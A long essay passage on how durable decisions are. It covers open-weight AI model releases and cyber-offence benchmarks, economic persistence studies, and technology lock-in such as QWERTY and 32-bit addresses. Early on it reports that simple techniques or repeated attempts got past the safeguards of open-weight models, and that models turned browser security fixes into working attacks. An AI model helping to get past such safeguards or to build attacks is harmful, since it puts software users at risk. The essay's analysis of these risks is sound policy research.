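The removals lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 points, about a sixth of what it would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3. But an attacker can use whichever model scores highest. Because DeepSeek's model is available, Moonshot's decision lowered the best open-weight score in the table by only 4.8 points, from 90.5% to 85.7%. That difference will last until somebody publishes a model that scores 90.5% or more. Releasing K3.1 Pro in its reduced form didn't raise the best score, because DeepSeek's model scores higher.

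K3.1 Pro's release changed more for sustained attacks than for exploiting single flaws, where it came second to a rival's release. In AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), models had to attack simulated computer networks over many steps. K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, and it was the first open-weight model to reach that level. Someone who looked only at Moonshot's test would therefore have underestimated the release's effect.

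According to Maier, Moonshot also compared K3.1 Pro with closed models, saying it remains behind those that have been public for at least three months. This is a poor baseline for judging misuse. Closed models have safeguards that their developers can enforce, so an attacker's real alternative to a new open-weight model is usually another open-weight model. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. The team works for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but AISI, which has no such interest, also found that safeguards on recent open-weight models hardly got in the way. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a task, a few repeated attempts were enough to get past the refusal.

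Holding a model back can also have a short-lived effect. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that attackers would get such abilities regardless. In July, AISI said more cautiously that it couldn't predict from its results whether open-weight models would repeat the April jump. By September, Fasano and colleagues judged that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could.

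The restriction kept the capability from attackers for about five months. During that time, according to Fasano and colleagues, the selected organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Repaired flaws stay repaired after attackers gain the capability, so the lasting benefit depends on how many of the flaws people fixed and how many of them attackers would otherwise have found first. Publishing a repair can help attackers for a while, because it shows them where the flaw was. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

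"Somebody else would have released it anyway" is also a risky argument when everyone uses it. If three companies each plan to publish equally capable weights in the same month, each can truthfully say that holding back would change almost nothing. But if all three held back, attackers would have to wait for a fourth company, so a rule that bound all three could make a large difference.

### When a few months decide who is first

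A shift of a few months can have permanent effects if it changes who is ahead at a critical time. MacAskill and Davidson imagine a country whose rival sees its lead in AI as a threat to its existence, even though the lead is only six months. They also think a single company might be ahead at the critical time, without the usual competitors. If being first brought lasting power, which is a separate question, an ordinary delay could determine who got it.

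How much a delay matters depends on how close the race is. Suppose developers A and B are working towards the same critical capability, and A's true lead is normally distributed around its forecast with a standard deviation of six months, so it will fall within six months of the forecast about two times in three. The table uses invented numbers to show what happens if A loses six months, perhaps by repeating a training run.

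| Forecast lead of A | Chance A is first | Chance after a six-month delay | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 69% | 31% | 38 |
| 12 months | 98% | 84% | 14 |
| 24 months | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1 |

The delay hardly changes A's chance of being first if A leads by two years, but more than halves it if A leads by three months. Raschka, Epoch AI and AISI measured lags of about two to seven months, so a six-month delay could well change the order of developers.

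The change matters only if A and B would act differently once they were ahead. If competition had already pushed both into building the same product under the same rules, it would matter little which one won. But a developer with no close rival escapes much of the pressure that makes companies alike, so its own habits and rules, including some that nobody thought important when they were adopted, would have much more influence.

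Release dates are a poor guide to who is ahead in such a race because, as Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with models they kept private. A company that finishes a model in March and publishes it in June can use it for its own research in the meantime. If it instead pauses training for three months, it falls three months behind.

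## Which shocks and policies of the past left lasting effects

Economists can sometimes identify the lasting effects of a past event by finding similar places that it affected differently, almost by accident, and comparing them decades later. For example, bombers might destroy one town and spare a similar one because clouds hid it. If the first town is still poorer fifty years later, the bombing is a plausible reason, because the second town shows roughly what would have happened without it.

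Such clean accidents are rare, because armies choose their targets. Researchers therefore look for an instrument, something that affected how heavily a place was bombed but did not otherwise affect its later outcomes. Sevilla's *Persistence* (2023), a review of seven papers in this field, describes an ideal study in three steps. The researcher finds a link between a past event and a present outcome, uses an instrument to show that one caused the other, and then works out how the effect lasted. For the last step, Sevilla recommends studying the children of immigrants. They live in the same country, so if they still differ according to where their parents came from, their parents probably passed the difference on.

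### Bombed cities and districts

In *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002), Davis and Weinstein tested whether the Japanese cities that lost the most population growth to American bombing in the Second World War grew faster afterwards. They studied 303 cities, using deaths and destroyed buildings per head to isolate the population change between 1940 and 1947 that the bombing caused. Cities would regain none of their lost growth relative to other cities if the damage were permanent, and one percentage point for every point lost if it disappeared completely.

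By 1960, cities had regained an estimated 1.05 points for every point lost. Adjusting for each city's prewar growth rate lowers the 1960 estimate to 0.76, but the adjusted estimate reaches 1.03 by 1965. Given the margin of error on the 1965 estimate, up to about 30% of the loss could have remained.

Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their earlier growth trends, even though the atomic bombs immediately killed at least 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. This suggests that returning refugees don't fully explain why bombed cities recovered, although bombing killed only about 1% of the population in the average city with casualties. Government rebuilding money accounted for less than one percentage point of growth in the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55% to 96% between 1947 and 1960.

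Davis and Weinstein think people came back to the bombed cities because of coasts, rivers and plains, which bombs don't destroy. The ranking of Japanese regions by population density in 1600 has a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking in 1998. The advantages that kept this pattern stable also erased the effect of the bombing, so a stable pattern does not by itself show that early events have lasting effects.

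In *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam*, Miguel and Roland (2011) studied a much poorer country and a heavier campaign. They compared 584 districts, using distance from the 17th parallel as an instrument for bombing. American and Soviet negotiators had set that line as the border between North and South Vietnam in 1954, and the heaviest bombing later fell near it. In 1999, about 41% of Vietnamese people lived in poverty. They estimated that going from no bombing to the average amount raised a district's poverty rate by 0.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.5).

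That is a fairly precise null result for an average district, but not for the worst-hit ones. A tenth of the districts received about 70% of the bombs, roughly seven times the average per district. At that intensity, the same interval runs from about 13 points less poverty to 25 points more. Miguel and Roland suggest that some effects may have lasted in Quang Tri, the most heavily bombed province. They also found evidence that extra state investment helped bombed regions recover, so the damage didn't simply fade by itself.

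Miguel and Roland's method also can't detect harm that the war did to Vietnam as a whole, because such harm would affect heavily and lightly bombed districts alike. In 2005, income per person was $3,256 in Vietnam and $8,666 in Thailand. Miguel and Roland think the war may explain part of that gap, but they call the idea speculative.

*Apocalypse Laos* (2021) reports lasting economic harm from the bombing of neighbouring Laos. Unexploded bombs might help explain why countries recovered differently. Miguel and Roland lacked complete data on these bombs for Vietnam, but note that they can keep farmland out of use and are expensive to find and remove. A buried bomb stays in place until somebody pays to clear it, and the reason to do so is less obvious than the reason to rebuild a destroyed bridge.

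### The slave trade and the plough

Other effects seem to have lasted for centuries. In 2008, the economist Nathan Nunn reported that African countries that lost more people to the slave trade between 1400 and 1900 were poorer in 2000. In Sevilla's replication, countries with slave exports one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher had incomes about half a standard deviation lower. Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon later found less trust among people whose ancestors had suffered more from the trade.

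Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013) argued that plough farming led to a sharper division between men's and women's work, and that the resulting attitudes persisted after the farming ended. In their data, fewer women do paid work today in societies whose ancestors used ploughs. They used the land's suitability for plough crops as an instrument for plough use, and found a similar pattern among the children of immigrants.

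Sevilla has doubts about both Nunn's income result and the plough result. Nunn's result comes from about 50 countries. With so few, a study tends to reach statistical significance only when it overestimates the effect, and Sevilla calculates that Nunn's estimate may be about three times too large. The causal estimate also disappears after controlling for how prosperous the countries were before colonisation. The plough result is no longer significant after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The corrected 95% interval for the link with women's work runs from −0.85 to +0.21 standard deviations, which includes both a very large effect and no effect.

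### Why neighbouring places mislead

Kelly (2019), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, raised a problem that affects the whole field. Rich places tend to border other rich places, so a map of income today has a few broad regions of high income. A map of something unrelated, such as medieval heresy trials, will also have a few broad regions where it is concentrated, and these will often line up with the rich regions by chance. Treating 200 towns as 200 independent pieces of evidence makes the match look overwhelming, when there are really only a handful of regions to compare.

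Kelly measured the problem by generating pairs of random maps and testing whether one predicted the other. Researchers usually call a result significant if its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error, is above about 2, because chance alone should produce that only 5% of the time. When places up to about a third of the map's width apart resembled each other, nearly half of these meaningless comparisons passed the test. For only 5% to pass, the cutoff would have had to be 5.5. Kelly then checked 27 published persistence studies against random maps of this kind, and only about a quarter of the results held up.

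Later papers cast more doubt on claims of lasting effects. Kelly, in *Understanding Persistence*, applied simple checks for broad geographical trends to 25 studies and found that effects typically shrank by more than half. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, re-analysed 30 studies with a stricter method that removes broad geographical patterns and then treats the data as a few large blocks of neighbouring places. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the 5% level.

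The table gives p-values for four of the studies. A p-value is the chance of seeing a link at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Study | Original analysis | With simple trends added | Conley and Kelly's full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slave trade and income | 0.003 | 0.022 | 0.24 |
| Slave trade and trust | under 0.001 | under 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough and gender roles | under 0.001 | 0.045 | 0.18 |
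| Medieval pogroms and Nazi-era persecution | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.07 |

Some of the change comes from other choices. Conley and Kelly added malaria as a control in the income study, for instance, and dropped Iceland and Djibouti from the plough study as outliers. Their method can also easily miss a real effect, because it usually divides the data into just four blocks, so a t-statistic has to reach 3.2 to count as significant. For the slave trade and income, they consider a less conservative calculation adequate, and it gives a p-value of 0.09.

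Sevilla considered Kelly's 2019 criticism and still concluded that the seven papers together offer moderate evidence of lasting effects, but warned that later checks could overturn some of them. Some study designs reduce the problem Kelly raised. The study of pogroms matched towns with others nearby, and its result weakened less than the others in the table. Studies of immigrants' children help because migration mixes people from different regions, although the plough study's result for immigrants' children also failed Sevilla's correction.

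Conley and Kelly stress that an insignificant result does not show that an effect is absent. Their re-analysis removes much of the evidence that the slave trade and the plough still have effects, but it provides no evidence that those effects have faded. The bombing studies provide better evidence of fading, at least for moderately bombed places, because their estimates are close to zero and fairly precise.

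### Votes that could have gone either way

A state referendum resembles a routine AI decision much more than a war does. The economist Zach Freitas-Groff, in a paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Persistence in policy* (2023), traced more than 800 policies on which American states had held close votes since 1900. He counted a vote as close if it fell within 2.5 percentage points of the passing threshold, usually 50%. A measure that gets 50.5% has about as much support as one that gets 49.5%, so chance largely determines which becomes law. Economists call this method regression discontinuity.

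Freitas-Groff found that narrowly passing raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. After a century, just under 80% of the measures that had narrowly passed were in force, compared with just under 40% of those that had narrowly failed. Repeal had therefore removed about 20 points of the original 100-point difference, and later adoption of the failed measures, which people tend to overlook, had removed about 40.

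Much of that later adoption came in the first years and decades, and then the gap became more stable. Freitas-Groff puts the half-life of the effect at about 50 years. Given the gap of about 40 points after a century, this implies that the effect faded by about 1.4% a year in the first fifty years and 0.4% a year in the next fifty. These rates are close to the 1% rate that gave an effect an 83% chance of lasting until lock-in under the earlier assumptions. Freitas-Groff thinks that getting a policy passed probably adds at least 100 years, on average, to its time in force. Organisations in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most effective ways to do good, had typically assumed about five years.

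He found similar persistence across topics and political leanings, and for policies with large and small budgets. His data best fit the explanation that people stop paying attention. A referendum draws attention to an issue for a while, but afterwards few people care enough to reopen it, whichever side won. He found no evidence that voters changed their minds or that policies built their own support. Policies that affected more people directly, or had more news coverage before the campaign, showed less persistence.

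Losing campaigners sometimes try again. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) found that places where a local land conservation measure narrowly failed went on to hold about half a referendum more, on average, than places where one narrowly passed. Freitas-Groff estimates that if campaigners never tried again, winning would have an effect of about 60 points instead of 40, although the higher figure rests on a strong assumption.

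According to LSE (2015), close elections to American legislatures can have lasting effects because the winners gain the advantages of incumbency and may then win re-election for decades. They also keep voting much as they did at the start of their careers, even when their districts disagree with them.

Only votes from the early twentieth century are old enough to contribute to Freitas-Groff's 100-year estimate. Close votes may also not represent all policies. In a simulation, he found that persistence after a century was about 25% lower for proposals with more than 55% support, because those proposals would more often have passed later anyway. His samples of ordinary legislation and of referendums abroad are smaller, though the pattern looks similar. He also measured whether a policy was in force, which doesn't show whether it still had any effect. For example, a law on the safety of horse-drawn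 carriages could stay in force for a century but affect almost nobody for most of that time.

### Are lasting effects rare?

Thorstad uses persistence research to support his argument from rapid diminution. He points out that even the bombing of Hiroshima had no lasting effect on the city's population, though he accepts that it had other long-term effects because it helped to end a war. He argues that if events on that scale often lack the lasting local effects people would expect, most ordinary acts are even less likely to have large effects on the distant future. He adds that findings of persistence are few and disputed, and mostly concern events whose immediate effects were also enormous. The slave trade, for example, may have affected incomes in 2000, but it also killed or enslaved millions of people at the time.

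Thorstad illustrates how rapid diminution would affect expected value by imagining an act whose long-run effects follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of ten lives saved. The chance of an effect worth more than 50 lives is then below one in a million, and astronomically large effects add almost nothing to the expected value. He doesn't claim that all acts fit this curve. If effects ten times as large were instead only five times as rare, each tenfold increase in size would add twice as much to the expected value as the one before, so the rarest outcomes would dominate.

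In both cases, nearly every act could have no noticeable lasting effect, so studies of typical events can't show which curve is right. If 1% of historical events had huge lasting effects, a random sample of 30 events would include none of them about 74% of the time. But economists tend to study dramatic events that they expect to have mattered, so when they find no lasting effects, that is stronger evidence that such effects are rare. Thorstad grants that some acts have a real chance of changing the long-run future far more than they change the present, and he relies on a separate argument about effects cancelling out for those.

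The referendum results count against part of Thorstad's reasoning, because they show that dramatic events don't always have longer-lasting effects than mundane ones. Half a percentage point of the vote in a state referendum could determine whether a policy was in force a century later, while Japanese cities recovered from firebombing in about 20 years. But his claim is about large effects, and a state policy can last a century without doing much good or harm in any given year. Most routine decisions could have small effects, even if many of those effects last longer than people expect.

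A referee for the paper objected that persistence studies may not be able to detect some kinds of lasting effect, and Thorstad invites anyone who shares that worry to offer other evidence. Comparisons between places miss anything that affects all of them equally. They are also poor at detecting the effects of one-off events, such as the founding of an international institution, and effects that spread to the comparison group.

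### What carries over to AI

If a fire destroys a data centre or a company loses a training run, the knowledge and demand that led people to build it usually remain, so the company or a competitor has good reason to replace it. Japanese cities recovered in a similar way. A rule is more like the buried bomb, because it stays in place until somebody decides to remove it.

If Freitas-Groff's explanation also applies to AI companies, the rules that last longest will probably be those hardly anyone notices, such as a default for how a model describes an obscure territorial dispute, because nobody has a reason to raise the subject. This is an analogy, though, because nobody has tracked a large sample of AI companies' decisions for even twenty years.

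Reversing a referendum usually takes a new campaign or an act of the legislature, while an AI company can change a default in its next update. So a company's rule would probably fade faster than a state's, unless staff copy it from one version to the next without reviewing it.

The details of a proposed AI law may matter less than whether legislators can bargain over it. Freitas-Groff found signs that when taxes or bills in the US Congress failed, a weaker version often passed later. If a strict reporting law for AI developers fails by one vote, a milder law may pass a few years later, and the lasting effect of the vote would then be the difference between the two laws.

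An AI decision can also affect everyone at once, for example if the leading developers all adopt the same default in the same year. Economists in 2075 would then have no unaffected group for comparison when measuring its effect. Miguel and Roland likewise could not compare Vietnam with a version of the country that had escaped the war.

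## How standards and designs became hard to replace

The policies that Freitas-Groff studied seem to have lasted because people stopped paying attention to them, but some technical standards have lasted despite decades of complaints. A standard is a shared way of doing something, such as arranging the letters on a keyboard, that lets different people's equipment and skills work together. Once enough people rely on a standard, anyone who abandons it alone is worse off.

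Economists explain this with increasing returns, meaning a technology becomes more valuable to each user as more people adopt it. For example, a fax machine is useless if nobody else has one, and aircraft improve as manufacturers learn from planes already in service. Hydroelectric power, by contrast, gets more expensive as it spreads, because builders use up the best dam sites first.

### Arthur's model of two technologies

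In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), the economist Brian Arthur imagined two new technologies, A and B, competing to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time in random order, and each chooses a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits more from a technology the more people have already chosen it.

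Take someone who prefers B. Let a and b be the value to her of A and B if nobody else used them, and let s be her gain from each earlier adopter. If n_A people have already chosen A and n_B have chosen B, she chooses A when

a + s · n_A > b + s · n_B

which rearranges to

n_A − n_B > (b − a) / s

So she gives up her favourite once A's lead exceeds the strength of her preference divided by the gain per earlier adopter.

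Suppose a is 10, b is 15 and s is 2, so A's lead has to exceed 2.5 users before someone who prefers B will choose A. If A has three users and B has one, A is worth 16 to her and B is worth 17, so she chooses B. If A has four users, it is worth 18 and she chooses A. People who prefer A were going to choose it anyway, so everybody now chooses A and its lead keeps growing. Arthur calls this lock-in, meaning only that one technology has captured a market.

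The order in which people arrive can decide which design wins. Suppose ten people arrive, five who prefer A and five who prefer B just as strongly.

| Order of arrival | Choose A | Choose B |
|---|---|---|
| Three who prefer A come first | 10 | 0 |
| Three who prefer B come first | 0 | 10 |
| The two types alternate | 5 | 5 |

The same ten people produce three different results, so even an observer who knew all their preferences couldn't predict the winner without knowing the order.

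The model also shows how much a single early choice matters. A's lead rises or falls by one with each arrival until one technology is three ahead. From a lead of d, A's chance of winning is (d + 3)/6, which is 50% at the start. It rises to two-thirds if the first person chooses A and falls to one-third if she chooses B, a difference of 33 percentage points. If the gain per earlier adopter were only 0.4, a technology would need a lead of 13 to win, and the first choice would make a difference of about 8 points. It would also take 169 arrivals on average for one technology to win, compared with nine. Early accidents therefore matter most when people care much more about what others use than about their own preferences.

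After lock-in, small interventions achieve little. When A leads by three, someone who prefers B is only 1 unit better off with A, so a subsidy for B of just over 1 unit would change her mind. When A leads by 20, the subsidy would have to exceed 35 units.

Some of the model's assumptions make lock-in more likely than it is in practice. Nobody owns A or B, so no company can sell B at a loss to build its early lead. The benefits of extra users also never level off. Arthur notes in an earlier version of the model, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), that if they do, both technologies can survive. The model shows how a small event could give one technology a lasting win, but not how often that happens.

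### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous example is the standard keyboard, named QWERTY after its first six letters. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to a mechanical fault. Christopher Sholes, a printer, applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. The metal arms that carried the letters on his machine struck the paper from below, out of the typist's sight, and jammed if she typed too quickly. Sholes spent about six years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams before the gun maker Remington took over production.

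In 1880 the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were starting to sell typewriters without the arms that jammed. One rival layout had a main row of ten letters that could spell over 70% of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main manufacturers of the armless machines began offering QWERTY as well.

David attributes this to touch typing, which people developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. Employers wanted machines that typists already knew how to use, and learners wanted to train on the machines employers owned. Typists couldn't easily learn a new layout, so manufacturers, who could change their keyboards cheaply, adapted their machines to the typists.

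David also argued that the industry had settled on "the wrong system". He relied on a 1940s US Navy experiment with a keyboard layout that August Dvorak had patented in the 1930s. According to the Navy's report, typists who switched to Dvorak gained enough speed to repay the cost of retraining within ten days.

Liebowitz and Margolis disputed this in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and again, for a general audience, in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). They eventually found a copy of the Navy report at an organisation that promoted the Dvorak keyboard. Fourteen typists had improved from 32 to 56 words a minute, or 75%, after 83 hours on Dvorak, while 18 others had improved by 28% with extra training on QWERTY. But the report compared first and last test scores for the Dvorak group and averages of several tests for the QWERTY group. Liebowitz and Margolis calculated that averaging just the initial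 tests cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak owned the keyboard's patent and was the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and a later researcher reported that Dvorak had run the experiment himself.

Earle Strong ran a better-controlled test of the Dvorak keyboard for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 100 hours of Dvorak training to regain their old speed. After that, they improved more slowly than ten similar typists who received extra training on QWERTY. This is good evidence against retraining experienced typists, but weaker evidence about which layout a beginner should learn.

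Other studies have found small differences. In 1973, six typists at Western Electric were 2.6% faster on Dvorak after 104 hours of training than they had been on QWERTY. In a 1978 study at Oregon State University, typists reached 97.6% of their QWERTY speed after 100 hours of training on Dvorak. Norman and Fisher (1981), in *Why Alphabetic Keyboards Are Not Easy to Use*, simulated expert typing on a computer and found Dvorak about 5% faster.

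If that figure is right, someone who types for four hours a day would save about 11 minutes a day and recover 100 hours of retraining in a little over two working years. Someone who types for half an hour a day would need about 17 years.

QWERTY also suited the machines of its time. On early Remington typewriters, neighbouring arms were the most likely to jam. Galbraith and Kay (2025) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight* that typing a Mark Twain book of about 145,000 words would have used neighbouring arms in succession 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak. QWERTY was therefore a sensible solution to a problem that later disappeared.

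Liebowitz and Margolis also point out that rival keyboards competed in public typing contests. In 1889 Thomas Osborne typed 142 words a minute for five minutes on a non-QWERTY machine. His speed supports their claim that QWERTY had serious competition, but hardly suggests that QWERTY won because it was faster.

People can now change keyboard layouts in software, but few have switched to Dvorak. Liebowitz and Margolis take this as a sign that Dvorak offers little benefit. Digitopoly's *Vox gets QWERTY wrong* (2017) offers another explanation, that switching remains inconvenient after retraining because a Dvorak typist has to change the settings on every shared or borrowed computer.

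Both sides agree that the layout lasted. A different decision in the 1870s might have given the world a different keyboard for 150 years, so the choice may score highly on contingency and persistence. But if the best alternative is only about 5% faster, the choice made little difference in any one year.

### Light-water reactors

A design can also become dominant because engineers have more experience with it. Light-water nuclear reactors use ordinary water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*, a gas-cooled design seemed likely to dominate in the early years of civilian nuclear power.

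Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted the design early and developed it heavily for submarines. By the time power companies began buying reactors, engineers had already spent years developing light water. Britain and France spent 15 years promoting gas-cooled reactors with graphite cores. They sold the last one in 1967, according to a history quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. By the end of 1975, light water dominated the world market, and only Canada's heavy-water design remained a potential competitor.

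Each reactor gave builders and regulators experience that made the next one of the same type easier to build. Compatibility explains little of why the design became hard to replace, because a power station doesn't need the same kind of reactor as its neighbour. The Navy chose the design for submarines, which need a compact reactor, but it spread to power stations on land, which have plenty of room.

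Cowan writes that many people consider light water reactors inferior to rival designs, but this is hard to test. Comparing working reactors favours the design that has received the most development, and comparing plans favours designs whose faults nobody has had the chance to discover. Arthur raises a similar difficulty about cars. Petrol engines gained a small lead over steam in the late 1890s, and nobody knows how good steam cars would have become with the same investment.

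### The 32-bit internet address

Every packet of data on the internet carries numerical addresses for its sender and destination. In the 1970s, engineers argued for about a year over whether an address should have 32 bits (binary digits), 128 bits or a variable length. In 1977 Vint Cerf, who was managing the work at the US Defense Department's research agency, settled on 32. He later explained that 32 bits had seemed enough for an experiment, but that the experimental design had stayed in use.

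A 32-bit address allows about 4.3 billion combinations, which was plenty for a research network. Longer addresses would also have immediately made every packet larger, on lines that were already slow. A packet carrying a single typed character took up 41 bytes, and 128-bit addresses would have increased that to 65.

By the early 1990s, engineers were forecasting a shortage of internet addresses. They began handing them out in blocks that better matched each organisation's needs, and in 1994 they described a way for many devices to share one public address. A home router, for example, gives phones and laptops private addresses and replaces these with its own public address when it forwards their messages. In 1995 engineers also published a replacement standard, IPv6, whose 128-bit format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses.

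The central pool of unused 32-bit addresses ran out in February 2011, but address sharing let the internet keep growing. By 2026, about half of Google's users reached Google over IPv6, some thirty years after the standard first appeared.

IPv6 spread slowly because a device that uses only IPv6 can't communicate directly with one that uses only the older IPv4. A company that adopted IPv6 early still needed IPv4 addresses to reach everyone else, so it paid for running both systems and gained little from the new one. Devices could also share IPv4 addresses, which made the shortage of them less urgent. Adoption has been fastest where a mobile or broadband company could move millions of customers at once without the customers having to do anything.

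The old standard still causes problems. Sharing addresses makes it harder for two home computers to connect directly, and companies buy spare 32-bit addresses for tens of dollars each. But the workaround kept these problems much smaller than early forecasts of a shortage suggested.

### Standards that people replaced

The 32-bit address itself came into use through a successful replacement. On 1 January 1983, the research network ARPANET switched from its original communication rules to the ones the internet still uses. The network connected only a few hundred computers at the time, and the Defense Department could cut off any that failed to convert. In 1982, ARPANET's managers had blocked for a day all traffic that used the old rules, as a warning.

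A government can coordinate far more people than that. Arthur's 1983 paper describes an island where drivers have no rule about which side of the road to use, and a dog running into the road might decide which side everyone ends up on. Once everyone has settled on a side, nobody wants to switch alone. Sweden moved all its traffic from the left to the right on 3 September 1967, although 83% of voters had opposed this in a 1955 referendum. The law made everyone switch at the same moment. Neighbouring countries already drove on the right and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which also helped.

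Companies can sometimes coordinate a change of standard without a government. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, notes that a railway gains more from a track gauge (the distance between the rails) when more connecting railways use it. In 1886, railway companies in the American South narrowed about 13,000 miles of track by a few inches in two days. They already set freight rates together through an association, so they had a way to agree on a date.

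Replacement can also happen without coordination if each user can switch alone and lose little. Personal computer users left Microsoft's text-based system DOS for Windows in the 1990s. Liebowitz and Margolis point out that Windows let people keep their hardware, whereas switching to Apple's Macintosh meant discarding much of it. Windows also ran most DOS programs, so the first people to switch, unlike early adopters of IPv6, didn't have to wait for everyone else.

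### Lasting choices and costly mistakes

A standard's survival does not prove that it was a mistake, though people often treat it as proof. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis avoid this error by distinguishing three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrate with imagined versions of the contest between two videocassette formats, VHS and Beta.

| Degree | Claim | Imagined example |
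|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice still has effects, but it did no harm | The formats were equally good, and VHS won by chance |
| Second | The choice turned out badly, but nobody could have known | Beta proved better only after VHS had won |
| Third | The choice was bad, and people had a workable way to do better | Most buyers preferred Beta but didn't know that others did too |

Liebowitz and Margolis think VHS was a reasonable choice, partly because its tapes recorded for longer. They accept that the first two degrees are common, but they doubt that markets often make avoidable mistakes and stick with them. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) describes a laboratory experiment that gives this view some support. In the experiment, published in 2009, Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan found no cases in which participants stayed with an inferior product. But a small group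 in a laboratory can switch much more easily than millions of typists who have never met.

If David is right that retraining would pay for itself in ten days, QWERTY was an avoidable mistake. Without the Navy's figures, the evidence is consistent with a harmless or slightly unlucky choice. The 32-bit address seems more unlucky than foolish. Engineers had considered longer addresses, but they had little reason to expect billions of users and good reason to save space.

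A sensible choice can become an avoidable mistake if people keep it after a better option becomes worth the cost of switching. Suppose a new standard would cost each user $100 to adopt and would be worth $150 to each of them, but only once everyone had switched. Each user would gain $50 if they all switched, but nobody gains by going first. Liebowitz and Margolis would call keeping the old standard an avoidable mistake only if somebody could organise the switch for less than $50 per user. If organising it cost $60 per user, they would call keeping the old standard efficient.

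That is a reasonable way to judge whether people should switch now, but it understates how much the original decision mattered. If the designers had chosen the better standard before anyone adopted the other, each user would have had the $150 benefit without paying to switch. The early decision therefore cost each user $150, even if correcting it now isn't worthwhile.

### What makes a standard last

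These cases suggest that a standard is most likely to last under four conditions:

- Many people use it and decide independently whether to keep it.
- They need to be compatible with one another.
- Nobody has the authority to make them all switch together.
- Switching is expensive for each of them.

| Case | Many independent users | Compatibility needed | No coordinating authority | High switching cost | Outcome |
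|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still standard after 150 years |
| 32-bit addresses | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Still in wide use alongside IPv6 |
| Driving on the left in Sweden | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Replaced in a day |
| ARPANET's original rules | No | Yes | No | Moderate | Replaced within months of the deadline |
| DOS | Yes | Yes | Partly | Low | Replaced as users upgraded |
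| Light-water reactors | No | Little | Partly | Yes | Still dominant |

Light-water reactors show that a design can last without meeting all four conditions. A few governments and power companies made most of the decisions, but accumulated experience still made the established design hard to replace.

The cases are also a biased sample. Economists write about QWERTY because it survived, and nobody studies the hundreds of minor standards that people dropped without noticing. The conditions can help show which of two standards is likely to last longer, but we can't use them to estimate how quickly either will fade.

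A standard can also become harder to replace as it spreads. In 1880, Remington could have changed its keyboard and annoyed only the owners of about 5,000 machines. By 1905, a manufacturer that wanted a new layout would have had to persuade typists, employers and typing schools across the country. Something similar can happen with AI chips and software interfaces, or with a law once companies and officials have organised their work to fit it. A design is easy to change while few people use it, but at that stage its designers may have little reason to think about the people who will later depend on it, as when Cerf chose an address length for an experiment.

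## AI architectures, chips and readable reasoning

Individual AI models last for months, but some of the designs they are built on last much longer. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Many run on graphics processors, which engineers first developed for video games.

### The hardware lottery

An idea can win in AI research because it suits the machines people already have. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) named this effect and argued that it can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures.

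Neural networks lost out to other approaches for decades. Researchers had most of the basic methods by the end of the 1980s, but training a network takes huge numbers of simple multiplications, and ordinary processors do only a few at a time. In 2012, a team at Google used 1,000 computers to train a network with a billion connections. A year later, researchers at Stanford and the chip company Nvidia trained one of that size on three computers with graphics processors, which do thousands of multiplications at once.

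The transformer suited these chips unusually well. Earlier language models worked through a passage one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before. A transformer can process every word of a training passage at once, dividing the work among thousands of small processors. As transformers spread, chip makers adapted to them. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, included what the company called a Transformer Engine, and programmers rewrote the transformer's slowest operations to run faster on Nvidia's hardware. As in Arthur's model, each adopter made the leading design more attractive to the next.

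*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips specialised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect designs such as text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and refines it over several rounds. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence hardware by developing methods for a new kind of chip before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build it.

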